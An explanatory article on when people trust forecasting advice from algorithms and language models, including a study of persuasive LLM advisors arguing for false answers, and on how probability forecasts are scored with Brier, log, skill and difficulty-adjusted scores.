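Experience in forecasting didn't make people better at using the advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

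### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest difference between the 2015 experiments and those of Logg and colleagues is whether people saw errors. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the advice's accuracy. They point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments, who also got no feedback, preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The two papers agree on this point, although others have cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

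However, feedback doesn't always turn people against algorithms. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that it does in studies where people forecast from several facts about a case, such as a student's application. Studies where people forecast from past values of the same quantity, such as monthly sales, have reported the reverse. But these studies also asked people to adjust their own forecasts, while the others asked them to choose a forecaster, so the method may have caused the difference.

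The way an experimenter measures trust can change the result. A person who thinks an algorithm is slightly worse than they are will never choose its forecast over their own. But they might sensibly move their estimate 40% of the way toward the algorithm's, because two imperfect estimates are often better than one. The experimenter would record aversion if they asked the person to choose, but a fair amount of trust if they measured the adjustment.

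The advice people say they prefer can also differ from the advice they follow. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in one study they liked a mixture of the two best. These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor seemed compared with them.

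*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants picked their own advisor. They tended to choose the mixture of human and algorithm when they could, but those who did revised their forecasts no differently from those who chose another source. Charging for advice had more effect. People asked for it more selectively, and it improved their accuracy more when they did ask.

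People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it competes with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past performance. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That doesn't explain all of it, because in the 2015 experiments, seeing the model err also made people less likely to bet on it over a stranger.

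The kind of decision may explain some of the remaining disagreement. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tested one explanation. The researchers propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated human and AI advice equally when they only judged the content. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision mattered little to the person, as is presumably the case when guessing a stranger's weight.

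These averages may not last. In a more recent meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) propose that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from study design. Experiments from before chatbots were in daily use are therefore a weak guide to how much people trust them now.

### Learning whether a language model is right

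Unlike the 2015 and 2019 experiments, the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested an advisor that could argue for its answers. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were tricky enough that people did no better than guessing.

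Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. In some conditions participants saw the right answer after each conversation, and in others they never did.

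The table shows the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question. The last three columns give the advisor's accuracy on the first four questions.

| Experiment | Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | 100% accurate | 50% accurate | 0% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
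| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human advisor | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment gives the best evidence on feedback because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% followed the advisor that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the accurate advisor and 48% followed the inaccurate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An advisor that had been wrong four times in a row could therefore still persuade about half of these participants to give up an answer they were sure of.

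Those who followed the previously accurate advisor in the third experiment also ended up with the wrong answer, since the advisor was now arguing for a false one. Still, many had good reason to believe the advisor over themselves, given what they knew at the time. The advisor had been right four times out of four, while 45% of the answers that participants in the study gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

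In the first experiment, 61% of participants who had seen their advisor fail four times still accepted its answer. This is harder to defend, because there were only two possible answers, and anyone who expected the advisor to stay wrong should have picked the other one. On average, participants who had this advisor rated their willingness to follow it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. As in Himmelstein and Budescu's forecasting studies, people's stated opinion of an advisor did not predict well what they did with its advice.

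People who received no feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the first four questions of the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But by the fifth question, the two advisors were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people had felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable unless someone confirmed that it had been wrong.

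### Trust that starts high

People trusted the advisor from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the language model in their first conversation adopted its answer, before they had any evidence of its accuracy. The figure was 90% after the model had been right four times, which was not a statistically significant rise, and 55% after it had been right only twice.

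The researchers conclude that people lose trust in language models more than they gain it. There is strong evidence that people start with high trust, but it's less clear whether a good record adds to it. The 83% starting figure came mostly from conversations in which the model argued for the truth, which made it more persuasive. In a fairer comparison, the starting figure was 74%, and a perfect record raised it by 16 percentage points while a mixed record lowered it by 19. When people got no feedback, in the second experiment, trust didn't systematically rise or fall over the conversations.

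In the fourth experiment, some participants had another person as their advisor. Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with them, participants ended up with their advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was a language model and 65% when it was a person. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the language model recognised it as an AI.

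The language model's record also mattered more than the human advisor's. On the last question, a perfect record rather than a mixed one made a difference of 35 percentage points for the model but only 6 for the human, and the 6-point difference could have been chance. This resembles the 2015 finding that mistakes reduce people's confidence in an algorithm more than their confidence in a person. But even with a mixed record, the model persuaded at least as many participants as the human advisors did, so people hadn't become averse to it.

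The human advisors may have gained little trust when feedback showed they were right, because they often explained the right answer badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall.

Conversation made the language model more persuasive whatever its record. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the advisor switched to its answer on the last question, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line message stating the answer. A good record made the one-line messages more persuasive too, so people were probably learning how often the source was right rather than forming a relationship with it. Participants who rated themselves as experts on the subject were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoy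 thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

These results come from an artificial setting. Each participant had five short conversations in one session, and nobody earned more for being right. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. The fourth used adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people can't learn without it comes only from the student experiments. The researchers told the models to defend false answers. A model that gets an answer wrong without being told to might defend it less skilfully, or drop it when challenged. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth used GPT-5.

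### What people learn from feedback

Feedback helped Jones's participants avoid a bad advisor, but it led many of Dietvorst's to abandon a good model. One reason is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. An advisor could have known the answer to a reasoning question, so four wrong answers in a row are strong evidence against it. A student's future ranking is partly unpredictable, so even the best model will often miss. People who treat every missed forecast like a wrong answer to a reasoning question will reject good forecasters along with bad ones.

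Feedback can also teach people to judge advisors by how often they do better, ignoring by how much. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 people made choices with real payoffs. In four of these studies, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries while a human and an algorithm gave conflicting advice. They learned to prefer whichever advisor favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when that option was worse on average. If one advisor's choices earned $1 more than a rival's on nine occasions and $20 less on the tenth, people who learn this way would come to trust that advisor, although following it for all ten choices would leave them $11 worse off than following the rival.

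However, this learning often overturned people's initial preference for a human or an algorithm. Seeing a run of results can change people's minds about AI, but whether it changes them in the right direction depends on what the results make easy to see.

People may also wrongly judge an AI on one task by its mistakes on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops needed and could delegate either prediction to an AI. They had a helpful rule for the easier crop but had to work out the harder one themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated fewer predictions about the easier one, even though the AI was still the best available forecaster for it. When the AI made errors on the easier crop, they delegated more predictions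 about the harder one.

The AI in that experiment only predicted water needs. If people treat language models the same way, the problem could be larger, because one chatbot may help the same person with a recipe, a tax form and an election forecast. A mistake in the recipe is much easier to notice than one in the forecast, but it is weak evidence of how reliable the forecast is.

In everyday use, feedback is often slower and less clear than in these experiments. Jones and colleagues note that people usually ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to spot. Users can get quicker feedback by asking questions whose answers they can look up, and checking the responses against them. Checking matters because suspicion alone did little to change people's behaviour in these experiments. The questions should be as close as possible to the ones the user cares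 about, because accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another.

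## How forecasts are scored

Counting how often an AI was right discards most of the information in its probability forecasts, because it treats anything above 50% as "yes" and anything below as "no". If one AI gives each of a hundred events a 51% chance and another gives each a 99% chance, both get the same score however many of them happen.

In the invented record of ten evenings, the informed forecaster (who said 80% or 20%) and the overconfident one (who said 99% or 1%) both called eight evenings correctly. Counting correct calls therefore can't distinguish them, although the overconfident forecaster's numbers could cost the concert organiser more. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) calls counting correct yes-or-no calls "extremely inefficient" as a way to compare forecasters, but the method is still popular. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*,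 Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, mostly on machine learning. Percent correct was the most common measure at two of the three.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of a dry evening therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the evening is dry and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is wet. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

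Because the score squares the errors, forecasters do best on average by being honest. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster reports q. The event happens with chance p, which gives a score of (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when the report equals the true chance and grows as the report moves away from it. The second term is the irreducible uncertainty, which no report can change because it doesn't contain q. For events with a 70% chance, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a forecaster who always reports the true chance scores 0.21 on average. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25, and someone who always says 100% averages 0.30.

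*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if they should expect any other report to score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but percent correct is only proper, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect the same score from reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

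Some scores that look reasonable encourage forecasters to exaggerate. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The chance that a fair die will land on six is about 17%, but under this score a forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. Scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration in the same way.

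Even with a proper score, a prize can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, someone in second place with a few games left should exaggerate their probabilities and hope to get lucky. The leader has the opposite incentive. MacKay, who was ahead near the end of the first tournament, protected that lead by submitting much more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. A company that wants its AI at the top of a leaderboard could face similar temptations. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any bonus proportional to the score.

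Published Brier scores don't all use the same scale. Some tournaments double the squared error, so that always saying 50% scores 0.5, and some writers reverse the sign so that higher is better. A reader needs to check which scale each source uses before comparing a 0.2 from one with a 0.3 from another.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score. Higher scores are better. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident misses much more heavily than the Brier score does.

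| Chance given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Minus infinity |

Metaculus points out that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster only 0.009 if the event happens, but loses 2.3 if it doesn't. A single miss at 100% would permanently ruin a forecaster's record, so the platform accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

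The two scores also penalize errors about small probabilities differently. Under the Brier score, forecasting 1% when the true chance is 5% adds as much to the average penalty as forecasting 46% when the true chance is 50%, because both forecasts are off by four percentage points. Under the log score, the first error adds about 13 times as much as the second. The larger penalty makes sense for events such as floods or bank failures, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a great deal. Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, because one of its main goals is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

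The two scores can also rank forecasters differently for another reason, which applies only when a question has more than two answers. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One forecaster gave Brazil a 50% chance of winning, with 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another gave 55%, 45% and zero. The second forecaster has the better log score, having given the actual result a higher probability. The first has a slightly better Brier score, because that score also depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the results that didn't happen.

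### Splitting a score into its parts

A Brier score of 0.196 doesn't tell a user whether the forecaster lacks information or is merely overconfident. Murphy's decomposition, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is how often the event happened overall. The other two parts require grouping forecasts by their stated probability. Discrimination is the squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and f, averaged over all forecasts. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group, also averaged over all forecasts.

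Half of the ten evenings were dry, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecaster. The informed forecaster's two groups of evenings were dry 80% and 20% of the time. Each frequency is 0.3 away from 0.5, which gives a discrimination of 0.3² = 0.09. The overconfident forecaster's groups had the same frequencies, but the stated probabilities were 0.19 away from them, which adds a calibration error of 0.19² ≈ 0.036.

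| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Informed | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.196 | −0.93 |

A user could remove the overconfident forecaster's calibration error by reading every 99% as 80% and every 1% as 20%.

The uncertainty term in this formula is the score of someone who knows only the overall frequency, so a better-informed forecaster can beat it. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one who foresees every outcome and has a Brier score of 0, and one who says 50% each time and scores 0.25. Murphy's uncertainty is 0.25 for both, even though the first forecaster's perfect score shows that none of it was irreducible.

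The decomposition is harder to use on real records. Few forecasts share exactly the same probability, so analysts have to group them into ranges, such as 60% to 80%, and the results depend on the cutoffs they choose. The method is best suited to repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that it is hard to apply to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons. Most tests of AI forecasters mix both.

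### Scoring a forecast of a number

Brier and log scores work for questions with a few possible answers. For a quantity such as temperature, a forecaster can give a probability distribution, which shows how likely each value is. The usual Brier-type score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score. The distribution gives a probability that the temperature will be at most 18 degrees, at most 19, and so on, and the score adds up the Brier scores for all such thresholds. A forecast therefore earns credit for probability placed near the actual value, as well as on it.

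Gneiting and Raftery note that the continuous ranked probability score is in the same units as the forecast, and that for a point forecast it equals the size of the error. This lets a user compare an AI that gives one number with an AI that gives a range of possibilities. Suppose one AI forecasts an evening temperature of 21 degrees, and another gives a normal distribution centred on 21 with a standard deviation of 2. If the temperature is 23 degrees, the first scores 2 degrees and the second 1.2. If it is exactly 21, the first scores 0 and the second about 0.5. If temperatures do vary as the second AI's distribution describes, the second AI averages 1.1 degrees and the first 1.6.

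### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw scores depend heavily on the questions. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a comparison of seven language models, the question accounted for 85% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who says 10% every day scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular day. That beats the informed forecaster's 0.16 on a set of evenings, half of which were wet. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

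One remedy is the skill score, which measures improvement over a baseline:

skill score = 1 − B/B_ref

Here B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_ref is the baseline's score on the same questions. A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, a forecaster who matches the baseline gets 0, and a forecaster who does worse gets a negative score. If the baseline is the overall frequency, the informed forecaster has a skill score of 0.36, the overconfident one 0.22, and the person in the dry town 0.

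*FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses a version in which abstaining scores zero. In its example, an agent lists four possible Super Bowl winners, including the Seattle Seahawks, the correct answer. But the agent gives the Seahawks only 15% and another team 55%, so its score is negative, and it would have scored higher by abstaining.

Skill scores don't make every comparison fair. An extra Brier error of 0.01 lowers the skill score by 11 percentage points in the dry town but by 4 points in a town where it rains on half of the days. MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments with different events and frequencies can't be compared fairly. Gneiting and Raftery show that skill scores are also generally not proper, which means a forecaster can gain by reporting a probability they don't believe. For the Brier version, that gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

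Metaculus's peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If three people give an event chances of 90%, 70% and 40%, and it happens, their peer scores are +53.1, +15.4 and −68.5. The scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so it doesn't count against those who chose to answer it. But an AI could earn a high peer score by competing against weak forecasters.

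The Forecasting Research Institute had a harder problem with ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters in the first sample and the latest models had no questions in common. The institute now adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

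adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For questions taken from prediction platforms, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Questions generated from data, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model to all the forecasters' scores to estimate how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. Budescu, Lewis and colleagues take a similar approach in *An IRT forecasting model*, using item response theory, a method for analysing tests.

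Suppose AI A forecasts close elections and has a Brier score of 0.15, while AI B forecasts events that rarely happen within a month and has a score of 0.07. Lower scores are better, but B's score doesn't show that it is the better forecaster, because its questions were easier. Market prices scored 0.20 on A's questions and 0.05 on B's. If both AIs answered the same number of questions, the average difficulty, measured by the market's score, is 0.125.

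| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Skill score against the market | 25% | −40% |

A scored better than the market and B scored worse, so A is the better forecaster despite having a worse raw score. This assumes the market was about equally well informed on both sets of questions. If traders had paid little attention to the elections, the market would have been easier for A to beat.

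The institute's note *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology* describes a test of the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The simulation supports using the adjustment when forecasters answer different questions, but real questions may differ from simulated ones.

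Dominus also found that the adjustment is too generous on hard market questions. When the market's squared error rises by one point, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a point, yet the formula subtracts the full point. Subtracting two-thirds instead would cut A's lead in the example from 0.07 to 0.02. Another limit is that forecasters who share no questions can be compared only through others who share questions with both. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that rankings become less certain as this overlap shrinks.

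### The Brier Index

Few people have a feel for squared probabilities, so in 2026 the institute began to publish its results as a Brier Index, where B is the average Brier score, adjusted for difficulty:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains that taking the square root of the error returns it to ordinary probability units, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher scores better. On this index, a forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0%. In the example above, A scores 73% and B scores 62%.

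The index is easily mistaken for the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% before every event that happens and 49% before every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, yet has an index of only 51%. Before any difficulty adjustment, a forecaster who knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening, and says so, gets 54%, which looks barely better than guessing. Epoch AI, a research group, describes 50% on this scale as an uninformed guess, but someone forecasting flips of a coin they know to be fair would also get 50%.

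The institute first said that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers pointed out the error. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 58% by forecasting 70%, and a score of 70% by forecasting 100%. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly with more questions, and with ten independent questions the best forecast to report is already close to the honest one. Taking the square root doesn't change the rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores first.

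A published index can also change when the forecasts haven't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made all the forecasts in July 2024. The average difficulty of the whole pool had risen, and the formula adds that average to everyone's score. Readers should therefore compare index values from the same date.

### Choosing a score for a decision

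A forecaster can score better than another and still cost a particular user more. The cost depends on the user's threshold for acting. For the concert organiser, this was a 30% chance of rain with the £3,000 stage cover and 10% with the £1,000 one. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score amounts to an average cost of errors over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that a threshold of 90% then counts as much as one of 5%, even for someone who acts at only one of them. The log score gives extra weight to extreme thresholds, so one of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the two scores can therefore rank the same forecasts differently.

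In the record of ten evenings, the Brier score ranks the overconfident forecaster ahead of the base-rate forecaster, and the log score reverses the order. But the overconfident forecaster was the better guide for the organiser when the cover was expensive, and the base-rate forecaster was better when it was cheap, so neither score gives the right order in both cases.

Users who know roughly what range of probabilities would lead them to act can average the losses over that range alone. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that do this, for instance for doctors whose threshold for ordering a biopsy lies somewhere between a 5% and a 20% risk. Someone who makes the same decision repeatedly can add up the losses that would have resulted from following each forecaster.

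An average score can also rank a less useful forecaster higher. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half of the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but does no better than chance on the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. This second forecaster gets about 0.10 overall and ranks higher, though an insurer would probably prefer the first. The paper recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

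In betting, profit depends on which side of the market price a forecast falls on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a market price of 50%. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, so it has a better expected Brier score. But a trader who follows the 45% forecast bets against the event and loses money on average, while one who follows the 90% forecast bets on it and profits. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice, where one group of language models had better calibration and Brier scores than another but made less money.

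The log score is probably the hardest for readers without statistical training to interpret. Metaculus says its users found it unintuitive that scores were always negative, which is one reason it publishes baseline and peer scores instead. The institute expects the Brier Index to be easier to understand than the Brier score, but hasn't reported testing this with readers. A skill score is easy to put into words if the baseline is named, as in "36% less squared error than always giving the past frequency". A cost in pounds needs the least explanation, but it applies only to people who face similar costs.

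## What one outcome or a short record can show

The scores in the previous section average a forecaster's errors over many questions, but people often judge an AI by one memorable hit or miss. A single outcome is usually weak evidence, and a record of ten or twenty forecasts isn't much better, yet experiments show that people react strongly to both.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, even when the person who made it couldn't have known that it would. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments with students. In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from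 −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also took account of what would have happened if he had chosen differently. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

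The last experiment most resembles relying on an advisor. The students imagined that a classmate twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card was evidence that the mystery deck held fewer red ones. But when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again, and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

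Baron and Hershey's samples were small, with 20 students in the first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Even the 44 who thought it shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, compared with 0.96 after a failure). Neither study included people who didn't learn the outcome, so it isn't clear whether people give too much credit for success, too much blame for failure, or both.

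These experiments asked about human decision-makers, so they don't show how strong the bias is when people judge an AI. Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that someone drawing cards from a deck learns about its composition only if they don't already know it. Users of a new AI forecaster are in that position, because they don't yet know how often its "90%" events happen. They should learn something from each outcome, but they need to know how much.

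### Reading a probability as a yes or a no

People also misread outcomes by treating the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction. In *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?*, Keren and Teigen (2001) found that people tend to treat any probability above 50% as a "yes". Someone who reads forecasts this way would say that a forecast of a 70% chance of a dry evening was wrong if it rained, and just as wrong as a forecast of 99%.

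Yates and colleagues reported in *Good Probabilistic Forecasters* (1996) that people often prefer forecasters who give extreme probabilities to better-calibrated ones. To someone who reads both 70% and 90% as "yes", the 90% forecaster seems to be making the same prediction with less hesitation. In the invented record of ten evenings, someone with this preference would choose the overconfident forecaster over the informed one.

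Whether a forecast seems right can depend more on its wording than on the probability behind it. Teigen (2025) described an early experiment in which one forecaster thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another thought it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group took the second forecaster to have the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two-thirds chose the first, whose wording emphasised that it could happen. A language model that answers in words could likewise seem right or wrong because of its phrasing.

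People can still prefer a forecast that states its uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted that day's basketball or baseball games with advice based on betting markets. According to the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), participants rated advice such as "there is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" more highly than a flat statement that the Cubs would win. Given the choice, more than 80% chose an advisor who gave approximate chances over one who made flat predictions.

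People disliked advisors who seemed unsure. They gave lower ratings to advice that began "I am not sure, but", whether or not the advice itself was certain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) mentions that people also disliked the word "probably", another exception to their preference for uncertain advice. That preference was stronger when the stated probability was larger, which fits the older finding that people like extreme forecasts.

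These participants rated the advice before anyone knew who had won. People may be happy to hear that the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning and still call the forecast wrong if the team loses. An AI company therefore has little reason to hide uncertainty when it gives a forecast, but it may still be blamed unfairly afterwards. The advisors in these studies were people, so the results may not hold for language models.

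### False alarms

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how repeated false alarms affect people's behaviour. Participants decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computerised decision aid recommended when to salt, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others.

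Participants who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no clear difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

Good advice can produce a high rate of false alarms. The concert organiser should hire the £1,000 stage cover whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. On evenings with a 15% chance of rain, the cover will be unnecessary 85% of the time. An organiser who counts each of these dry evenings as a mistake will soon ignore the advice, saving £1,000 whenever it stays dry but losing £10,000 when it rains.

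### How much one hit or miss is worth

How strongly an outcome supports one explanation over another depends on how likely it was under each. For example, an AI that gives an event a 90% chance may be calibrated, so that its "90%" events happen 90% of the time, or overconfident, so that they happen only 70% of the time. A miss, where the event doesn't happen, has a 10% chance if the AI is calibrated and a 30% chance if it is overconfident, so it favours overconfidence by 3 to 1. A hit favours calibration, but only by 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1.

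Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios. Multiplying one by the odds a person gave before seeing the outcome gives their new odds. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of overconfidence at 75% after one miss. Someone who already had good reason to think calibration four times as likely should still favour it after the miss, by 4 to 3. After one hit, someone who started with even odds should put the chance of calibration at only 56%.

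If the outcomes are independent, the ratios for successive forecasts multiply. The table shows what different records of "90%" forecasts are worth.

| Hits | Misses | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Calibrated, 1.3 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Overconfident, 3 to 1 |
| 9 | 1 | Calibrated, 3.2 to 1 |
| 8 | 2 | Overconfident, 1.2 to 1 |
| 7 | 3 | Overconfident, 4.6 to 1 |
| 23 | 3 | Calibrated, 12 to 1 |
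| 24 | 2 | Calibrated, 46 to 1 |

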